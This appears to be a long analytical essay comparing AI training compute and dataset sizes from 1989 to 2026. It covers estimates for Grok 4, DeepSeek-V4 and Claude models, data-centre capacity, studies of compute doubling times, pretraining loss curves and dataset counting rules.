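These totals are somewhat low because they leave out the computation used to compare tokens with one another and cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text.

Token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable, because each uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. Its tokenizer first learns an ordinary vocabulary of words and parts of words, then adds tokens that span several words, so a common phrase can become a single token. With any of the other tokenizers in the comparison, the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens. A difference of 20 per cent matters when ranking this year's models, but hardly at all in a comparison with 1992.

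Not all of these tokens come from text written by people. The count for Llama 4 includes pictures and video, which software cuts into small patches that each become a token. For Qwen3, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of textbook passages, questions with answers, and computer code. Such synthetic data is an old idea. Pomerleau drew artificial roads to train ALVINN, and TD-Gammon learned from games it played against itself. Synthetic data lets developers produce more examples of kinds that are rare on the web, but it also means that a larger token count doesn't necessarily mean they found more text. Generating it also takes computation, which is not normally counted in the new model's training compute.

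Reinforcement learning adds data that the pretraining count omits. DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then from its own scored attempts at new problems. A single model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the specialists gave to each token. The models produced the data for the last two steps during training, so the developers needed problems and graders more than text.

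Reinforcement learning can add a great deal to what a model can do, judging by the figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, with its score on an index of many tests. A detailed account in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives nearly the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, between 0.902 and 0.904, but index scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them, with a loss of 0.876, and scored only 137. The models differ in other ways too, but OpenAI built o1 and o3 around reinforcement learning, which is the most likely reason for a lead that counts of pretraining tokens would not have predicted.

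### The largest known training run

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 50 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI based this figure on xAI's disclosures about the training of Grok 3, for which it estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and on an assumption about how much xAI scaled up for Grok 4. It says that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant.

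Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (hours of work by one Nvidia H100 chip), which allows a rough check of the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, also from Epoch AI, lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and the peak is half that with 16-bit numbers. At peak speed, the chips would do 1.75 × 10²⁷ operations in that time in 8 bits or 8.8 × 10²⁶ in 16. The estimate therefore implies that they ran at 29 per cent of peak in the first case and 57 per cent in the second. The usual range is 30 to 50 per cent, so the two figures agree best if xAI used a mixture of formats or if the true total is a little lower. The check would not reveal an error in the number of hours, because both figures depend on the same statements by xAI.

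Which training run is the "largest known" also depends on what companies disclose. Epoch AI notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has little data on closed models after early 2025, so someone may well have finished a larger run since Grok 4.

Extending an old trend is a poor substitute for such data. Each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had followed this pattern, but OpenAI did not. GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, had disappointed many people a few months earlier.

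### Anthropic's disclosure

In the same December 2026 article, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable anywhere when they came out. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. In early 2025, however, Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

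Anthropic's statement puts most of its models below 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that laws in California and New York use for regulating a model, but gives no figures for individual models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the further remark that many models used "considerably less" and reports that the totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting anything Anthropic said.

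In his reply, Nesov explains why his own published estimates were wrong. He had put the original training of the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that Anthropic used the equivalent of 50,000 H100s and 8-bit numbers. He now guesses that it used half as many chips and 16-bit numbers. An H100 does half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so the two changes together cut the total by a factor of four, to roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both original assumptions were reasonable, and nobody outside Anthropic could have checked them.

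Estimates based on test scores may be systematically too high. Epoch AI tested its method on seven models whose compute it knew, leaving each out in turn and predicting its compute from its scores. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and five were too high. The worst put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Seven cases are too few to prove a bias, but there is reason to expect one, because a developer who finds a more efficient way to train can get higher scores from the same compute, which raises the estimate. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores for that reason. It also gave no figures for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores depend partly on long reasoning when answering.

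It is harder to tell how far Anthropic's statement applies to other companies. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the company cannot see its rivals' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If he is right, outsiders may have overestimated Anthropic's training compute by more than OpenAI's or Google's. DeepSeek-V4 is some independent evidence that a strong model does not need 10²⁶ FLOP. Its developers used about a tenth of that for pretraining and judged the model to be three to six months behind the best closed ones.

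For a closed model from 2025 or 2026, an uncertainty of a factor of ten seems about right, and an estimate based on test scores is more likely to be too high than too low. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model that the statement does not cover, was already labelled "speculative", and the new information makes a lower value more plausible. It also casts doubt on counts of models above a threshold, such as Epoch AI's projection that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The estimate for Grok 4 is less affected because it is based on hardware, not test scores.

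Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because a company needs it for experiments and for producing synthetic data as well as for the final training run. But he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single model.

### The clusters

A cluster is a large group of chips with a network fast enough to let them train one model together. xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By Epoch AI's count, Colossus had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. At the larger size, it would have needed 51 days to supply the run's 246 million H100-hours. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, but the surrounding equipment roughly doubles that, and cooling adds a fifth to the total. Average power use is about three quarters of the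 maximum, so each chip accounts for 1.3 kilowatts and the whole run for 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

The gap in training compute since 1989 comes from more machine time and faster machines. The digit network trained on one Sun-4 for 72 hours. Grok 4 used about 200,000 machines for 17 times as long, or 3.4 million times as many machine-hours. The average speed per machine rose from about 250,000 FLOP/s to 565 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 2.3 billion. Multiplying the two factors gives a total gap of just under 8 × 10¹⁵. Faster machines account for more than nine of the sixteen orders of magnitude, and more machine time accounts for most of the rest. Part of the gain in speed comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

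Since then, the largest sites have grown much faster than the largest known run:

| Site | Date | Computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| Colossus 1 | February 2025 | 200,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 2025 | 300,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | October 2025 | 370,000 |
| New Carlisle | March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 760,000 |
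| Colossus 2 | July 2026, projected | 1,100,000 |

Many of these sites use other chips, such as Amazon's Trainium, whose 8-bit peak speeds Epoch AI converts into H100 equivalents. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in the world. With chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in nine days if it ran nothing else. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so 23 runs would take 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as one Grok 4 run.

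The companies use most of this capacity to answer users and run experiments, rather than for final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Anthropic's campus in Indiana had the equivalent of about 500,000. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 500,000 H100s would take four days to do 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or eight days in 16-bit. If most Claude models took fewer operations than that, Anthropic could have trained any of those models at this one site in about a week.

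### Then and now

The table compares the early systems and datasets with current ones. The modern text figure is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because that model trained on text alone. The modern labelled image sets are ImageNet and JFT-3B. ImageNet has 14 million photographs with labels that people checked by hand. JFT-3B is a private Google collection of about 3 billion pictures with partly automatic labels. Both are older than the language models, but they are still good examples of what each labelling method can produce.

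| Then | Now | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | | |
| Digit network, 1989: 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Digit network | Most Claude models of 2026: under 10²⁶ FLOP | Under 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Digit network | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Berkeley speech network, 1998: 1 to 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | Grok 4 | 8 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹¹ |
| **Labelled images** | | |
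| NIST Special Database 19: 800,000 | ImageNet: 14 million | 18 |
| Postal digits: 7,291 | ImageNet | 1,900 |
| Postal digits | JFT-3B: 3 billion | 400,000 |
| **Text** | | |
| IBM's trigram corpus, 1992: 583 million words | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 33 trillion tokens | 57,000 |
| Treebank of Wall Street Journal text: 1 million words | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 million |
| Elman's recurrent network, 1990: 27,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2 billion |

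The first ratio, about 10¹⁶, is the appropriate measure of the gap between a well-known early success and the largest known training run. Allowing for a factor-of-two error either way in the Grok 4 estimate, and for the possibility that LeCun and colleagues did the extra curvature calculation for every image, the ratio could be between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10¹⁶. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the modern model lowers the ratio by a factor of 50, a larger change than any of these uncertainties makes.

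Compute has grown much more than data because it depends on the size of the network as well as the number of examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, about 770,000 times the 64,000 multiply-adds per image in the digit network. It also trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 200 million times the 167,693 images the digit network processed, counting repeats. Multiplying these two ratios gives the 1.5 × 10¹⁴-fold increase in compute shown in the table.

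The Berkeley speech network is a better baseline for measuring how far the top of the field has moved. Its developers used all the special hardware they had for three weeks, which is closer to what xAI did than three days on one workstation. Starting from this network instead reduces the gap to a factor of about 10¹¹. But this comparison covers nine fewer years, and the Berkeley network is only the largest of the six early systems compared above. Someone with access to a supercomputer could have trained a larger one.

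A large budget would not have let anybody in the 1990s train a modern model, because even the fastest machine was far too slow. At the 1.34 trillion FLOP/s it reached in late 1997, ASCI Red would have needed about 230,000 years for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining and 12 million years for Grok 4. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that a network would run as efficiently as the equations in the TOP500 test and that the machine had enough memory to hold the network.

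The size of the gap in labelled images depends mostly on who does the labelling. The ratio between the largest hand-labelled sets is only 18, though a handwritten character is much quicker to label than a photograph with thousands of possible categories. Starting from the postal digits gives a ratio of 1,900, which better reflects what one famous network had to learn from. The ratio of 400,000 depends on counting labels that nobody checked one by one. It is a fair measure of how many more pictures a network can learn from, but is little guide to how much more labelling people have done.

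Unequal comparisons can inflate the gap, most clearly for text. IBM's corpus and DeepSeek's are comparable because both are plain text for predicting the next word and each was among the largest of its time. DeepSeek's is tens of thousands of times larger. The ratio is 57,000 if each token counts as a word, but perhaps 42,000 after adjusting for the fact that a token is on average about three quarters of an English word.

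Using the treebank as the 1990s figure gives a ratio nearly 600 times as large, but the treebank does not represent the amount of text people had then. Its Wall Street Journal text, which language-model researchers long used as a standard test, has only about a million words because its trees were corrected by hand. A program that predicts the next word does not need those trees. The treebank should be compared with modern collections of hand-corrected trees, not with a language model's 33 trillion training tokens.

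Elman's network is a fair baseline for measuring how much more text neural language models learn from now, and it gives the largest data ratio in the table, over a billion. However, Elman wanted to study how a network learns grammar, so he wrote a program to generate the 27,000 words as simple sentences and was not trying to collect as much text as possible.

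## How the growth of training compute has been measured

Grok 4 used roughly 10¹⁶ times as much training compute as the digit network. To find out when this gap opened, researchers have to estimate the compute used to train many models from many years. Four studies published between 2018 and 2022 did this, and their doubling times range from 3.4 months to more than two years.

### From a list of models to a doubling time

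The method is much the same each time. The researchers choose well-known models, estimate the training compute of each by counting operations or timing the hardware, and plot the logarithm of the compute against the publication date. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the points scatter around a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

C is the training compute in FLOP, t is the date in years, and b is the slope in orders of magnitude per year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time is 0.301 / b years.

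Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to training compute from 1952 to 2010. It rises 9.8 orders of magnitude in 58 years, or 0.169 orders of magnitude per year, which is a doubling time of 21.3 months. Their paper also gives 20 months in its abstract and 18 in its conclusion. The 18 months probably comes from rounding the slope to 0.2 before calculating the doubling time.

The researchers listed a model only if it learned from data, came with experimental results and advanced the state of the art. It also needed some sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical influence or use in a major product. Models from 2020 onward were too new to have many citations, so the researchers used their own judgment.

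They then tested how much the slope depended on which models were in the list. They drew 1,000 random samples from the list, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all, varied each compute estimate by up to a factor of two, and fitted a line to each sample. The interval around each doubling time covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. An error that changes all the estimates by the same factor moves the line up or down but does not change the doubling time.

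### Why the studies disagree

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute* in 2018. Using data from 15 systems, they found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. That is about 18 doublings, or just over five years of growth. The period runs from September 2012, the date of the image-recognition network AlexNet, to the end of 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves.

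Girish Sastry and colleagues extended the *AI and Compute* study backward in 2019 by adding ten older papers. They found that training compute doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov extended the study forward with seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled soon after it appeared. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown 500-fold in the two and a half years between them.

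| Study | Models | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2019 | 10 older papers added | 1959–2012 | About 2 years |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 7 newer models added | 2018–2020 | More than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72, without the largest | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
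| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 of the largest | Late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |

The 5.7-month doubling time is sound, but the paper's summary table gives a wrong figure next to it. The table shows training compute for these models reaching 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2022, which would mean a doubling time of about a year. The paper's detailed results give 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is consistent with 5.7 months.

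Sevilla and colleagues' data support the 3.4-month doubling time. The 31 models in their list from AlexNet to AlphaZero give a doubling time of 3.7 months. For the years from AlphaZero to early 2022, the figure is 4.5 months. The doubling time for the two periods together is 5.7 months, longer than for either alone, because the separate trend lines do not meet. The line for the earlier period ends at 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the later one starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, one-twentieth as much.

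The Go programs of 2016 and 2017 explain much of the difference between Amodei and Hernandez's findings and Lyzhov's. These programs used far more compute than anything else of their time. Amodei and Hernandez's trend line was steep because it ended with them. Lyzhov compared later models with the same programs and so found little growth.

A difference of a few months in doubling time has a large effect over several years. In seven years, training compute grows by a factor of 27 million if it doubles every 3.4 months, but by a factor of 27,000 if it doubles every 5.7 months. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used the 3.4-month figure to project the cost of future training runs and concluded that such growth could not last.

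### A separate trend for the largest models

Sevilla and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They think a separate group of models emerged in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program. Large companies paid for these models, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as models in the main trend. The paper therefore describes three eras: slow growth before 2010, fast growth afterwards, and a "Large-Scale Era" in which a few very expensive models follow their own trend.

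"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" first picked out large-scale models by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce the choice. The rule counts a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its training compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it.

Such a rule produces an upper group in almost any data. In a normal distribution, 22 per cent of values lie at least that far above the average. Sevilla and colleagues classed 19 of their 79 models from 2016 onward, or 24 per cent, as large-scale, so the size of the group is no evidence that it is separate. They also name 13 models, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go in either group. Lowering the threshold enlarges the group from 20 models to 32 but changes its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The growth rate is therefore fairly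 robust to the choice of threshold, but this doesn't show that there are two kinds of model.

Spending is better evidence. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, more than earlier trends predicted. But estimates for later large models are lower, at $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. A few projects clearly had unusually large budgets around 2017, but whether they began a lasting trend is less clear, and Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

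Extending the large-scale line to July 2025 gives about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Grok 4 took about 35 times as much. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling time of 5.2 months, with a range of 4.6 to 6.0, so compute for the largest language models has grown about as fast as it did for Sevilla and colleagues' smaller models. The ten-month doubling time was either noise or a temporary slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues had suggested both explanations. They listed the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets and unpublished models as possible causes of a slowdown.

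The results by field support the same conclusion. From 2009 to 2022, training compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models. For games, the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval was so wide that the data could not rule out a decline in compute.

### How firm the early trend is

The slow trend before 2010 rests on much less data, with only 19 models in 58 years. The trend line accounts for 77 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so if the models were spread evenly over the period, a typical one would be a factor of 35 above or below the line. The digit network lies almost exactly on the line, partly by luck.

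The data are so scattered that the doubling time could be anywhere from 17 to 29 months. From 1990 to 2010, training compute would have grown about 2,500-fold at the central estimate of 21.3 months, about 300-fold at 29 months, and about 18,000-fold at 17 months. The interval itself is approximate, since a second run of the same test in the paper gives 16 to 31 months, or growth of between 200-fold and nearly 30,000-fold.

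The interval also assumes that growth was steady from 1952 to 2010, but Moravec's series of machine speeds has a plateau until 1990 and then grows 1,000-fold in ten years. Sevilla and colleagues' trend line rises only 50-fold in the 1990s. Training compute need not follow machine speed, since researchers can also run a machine for longer. Still, growth after 1990 may well have been faster than the average for the whole period, though nineteen models are too few to tell.

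Choosing famous models adds another uncertainty, because fame depends more on influence than on size. Sevilla and colleagues expect a longer list to make early growth look slightly slower, since small experiments from recent decades are easier to find than equally small ones from the 1950s. Their list also over-represents academic papers in English and omits most commercial systems.

Removing outliers probably made little difference to the early trend. The researchers dropped five of their 123 models because they used very little compute compared with others published within a year and a half. The examples they give, such as programs for poker and hide-and-seek, come from the recent period. Before 2010, a model had on average only one other model published that close to it, which is too few to judge what was normal. The researchers kept the unusually large models because they wanted to study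 the training runs that used the most compute.

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate line to the ten early models that each used more compute than any before it, and got a doubling time of 19.9 months, close to the 21.3 months for all 19 early models. But these ten set records only within the list, and the Berkeley speech network lies far above their line too, so the study provides little evidence of how fast the true maximum grew.

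### When fast growth began

Many accounts date the start of fast growth to 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. AlexNet was large, ran on GPUs and beat the older methods, but earlier networks had some or all of these features. Researchers were training convolutional networks on GPUs by 2006. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues used GPUs for a network of 100 million parameters, and in 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues broke the record on MNIST with a network about as deep as AlexNet. Speech researchers also turned to deep networks between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's victory.

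Moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 barely affects the growth rates. The early doubling time falls from 21.3 to 19.6 months, and the later one rises from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The move has more effect on how well the lines join. With the boundary at 2010, the early line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one starts at 10¹⁵, five times higher. With the boundary at 2012, the jump is more than thirtyfold. A jump of that size is less plausible than a change of slope, which favours the 2010 boundary.

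### Dividing the gap by period

At the central rates, training compute grew about 2,500-fold from 1990 to 2010 and about 3 billion-fold from 2010 to 2025. Together, that is a factor of 8 × 10¹², a thousandth of the gap between the digit network and Grok 4. The rates describe typical milestone models, and Grok 4 is not typical. The breakdown of the full gap below uses the trend line for all models after 2010, extended to July 2025, when Grok 4 came out.

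| Part of the gap | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From the digit network to the early line in 2010 | 3,100 | 3.5 |
| Jump between the two lines in 2010 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Growth of the later line, 2010 to July 2025 | 10 billion | 10.0 |
| Grok 4's distance above that line | 50 | 1.7 |
| Total | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 15.9 |

Nearly twelve of the sixteen orders of magnitude thus date from after 2010. The uncertainty about the early trend makes little difference, because even 18,000-fold growth between 1990 and 2010 would be only 4.3 orders of magnitude, a little over a quarter of the total. Extending the later trend line past 2022, where the data end, is fairly safe because Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth is slightly higher than the line's growth rate.

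For the largest training runs, the share of growth that came before 2010 may be even smaller. The Berkeley speech network of 1998 already used at least as much compute as a typical milestone model of 2010. Almost all the growth since that network therefore came after 2010, unless the list omits a much larger model trained between 1998 and 2010.

Mixing typical and exceptional models can exaggerate growth. Epoch AI's website summary of the 2022 study reports a 10-billion-fold increase in training compute since 2010 and a doubling time of five to six months. But doubling every 5.6 months for twelve years would produce only about a 55-million-fold increase. The larger figure presumably compares an ordinary model of 2010 with one of the largest of 2022. Sevilla and colleagues separated the two kinds in the paper itself.

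The early growth was close to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so better hardware could account for most of it. Growth after 2010 was far too fast for better hardware alone to explain, so developers must also have used more chips for each training run or trained for longer.

### Loss as another measure

A count of operations measures the computation used in a training run, not how much the model learned. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much their models had learned. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should all adopt this measure and base shared safety limits on it. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

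The loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Doing the same for every token in a test text and averaging the logarithms gives the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

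Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls this number log-perplexity. IBM's researchers calculated the same kind of average for their trigram model in 1992, but per character instead of per token.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token. The probabilities are so high partly because the test text is computer code from OpenAI's own codebase, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

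Two models trained with the same compute can reach different losses because one has better training data or a better design. Compute counts don't include these gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from public methods by training small models with the designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and better designs to a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, one operation in 2025 did as much as 44 in 2019. Compute that grows fivefold a year increases about 16,000-fold in six years, so on these figures the extra compute mattered more. But the largest runs in the study used about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, and the leading companies do not publish their best methods.

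The OpenAI curve also has a bend that compute estimates could not have revealed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

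The bend does not necessarily mean that research suddenly sped up. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it succeeded, around March 2026, two years of ordinary research reached its models at once and it had plenty of unused computing power for larger runs. This explanation seems at least as likely as a lasting acceleration, but the curve is not enough to tell which is right because OpenAI did not publish the compute of each run. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

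The flat part of the curve is also questionable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, the curve could hide some of the progress after GPT-4. OpenAI also admits that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

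Comparisons between companies are harder still. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. Anthropic measured it with its own test data and units, so only its shape, not its height, can be compared with another company's curve. Patel and Han scored their models on question-answering tests instead of loss, because a model whose training data resembles the test text will predict that text better, whether or not it is more capable.

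Loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, as with GPT-4o and o3. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of Kaplan's article, gives another example, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also objected that a developer can change the loss by altering the training recipe or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

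Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture, though he is unsure whether it holds for closed models. On this estimate, about half the recent improvement in open models would not show up in their pretraining loss. Training compute can include reinforcement learning, if the developer reports it, and is the only one of the two measures that goes back to 1989. OpenAI's loss curve begins in 2022, when most of the gap had already opened.

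## How the growth of training data has been measured

Training data has no common unit like the FLOP, which measures compute for every kind of model. An example can be an image, a word, a second of speech or a position in a game, and researchers have no agreed way to convert one into another. To measure the growth of data, they have to choose a unit and decide which models to count. Both choices greatly affect the measured rate. Epoch AI alone has published growth rates of 1.7-fold, 2.4-fold and 3.7-fold a year for language data.

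### Counting rules

Epoch AI's guide, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, measures datasets in images for image recognition, words for language models and speech recognition, and timesteps for programs that learn by playing games. By these rules, a 16-by-16-pixel digit from 1989 counts as much as a modern photograph. Counting bytes would give large images too much weight, since a photograph with ten times as many pixels does not contain ten times as much information.

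The size of a speech dataset depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. TIMIT's 1.8 million frames contain only about 68,000 words, at the guide's rate of 13,680 English words per hour. That rate seems sound, since Switchboard's 3 million words in 240 hours come to 12,500 per hour. But the guide's worked example for Deep Speech 2, a 2015 speech recogniser trained on 11,940 hours of English, mistakenly uses 820,800 words per hour, which is 60 times the guide's own rate. The result is 9.8 billion words instead of 163 million.

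The guide measures translation data in words in its summary table, but in pairs of sentences in its detailed section. For one well-known translation network of 2014, the count is 348 million words or 36 million sentence pairs.

The size of a text dataset can be counted in words or tokens. The guide converts at 0.75 English words per token, but Epoch AI has not done this consistently in its table of language models. The table gives 9 trillion for DBRX, which Databricks reportedly trained on 12 trillion tokens, but 15 trillion for Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. It lists two sizes of Llama 2 at 1.5 trillion and 2 trillion, although Meta trained both on the same 2 trillion tokens. An error of this size hardly matters in a series that rises a millionfold, but it can reverse the order of two models from the same year.

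According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, the database records the number of distinct examples, however often a model trains on them. The digit network therefore counts as 7,291 images, although it processed 167,693, counting repeats. For GPT-3, the same rule gives a larger figure than the amount of data processed. OpenAI assembled 499 billion tokens, which the counting guide converts to 374 billion words. But dividing the model's training compute of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP by six times its 175 billion parameters gives only about 300 billion tokens processed in training.

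Many developers now publish neither the size of their training data nor the compute they used. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) forecast when language models would use up all public text. They had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, two of the largest models of the time, out of their measurement of past growth. From estimates of compute, they guessed that each had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's table now lists 4.9 trillion words for GPT-4, which is about half that amount after converting tokens to words.

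### Three growth rates for the same thing

Pablo Villalobos and Anson Ho made Epoch AI's first estimates of dataset growth in 2022. They collected more than 200 notable models and fitted a trend line for each field, as the compute studies had done. From 79 language models, they estimated that language datasets grew by 0.22 orders of magnitude a year (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.28), doubling every 16 months. From 55 vision models, they estimated that vision datasets grew by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 40 months. Vision datasets grew slowly partly because researchers kept reusing the same ones. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 trained on MNIST or ImageNet. Villalobos and Ho had only 10 to 13 models each for speech, games, drawing and recommendation, and advised scepticism about those results.

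The early part of the language trend is based on few models. The trend covers 79 models over 32 years, an average of two or three a year, and most of them are probably recent. In the similar list that Sevilla and colleagues used for compute, only 19 of 123 models date from before 2010, so the number from before 2000 must be very small.

| Estimate for language data | Period | Growth per year | Growth over 15 years at this rate |
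|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Ho, 2022 | 1990–2022 | 1.7-fold | 2,000-fold |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | 2010–2024 | 2.4-fold | 500,000-fold |
| Epoch AI's website | 2010–2025 | 3.7-fold | 330 million-fold |

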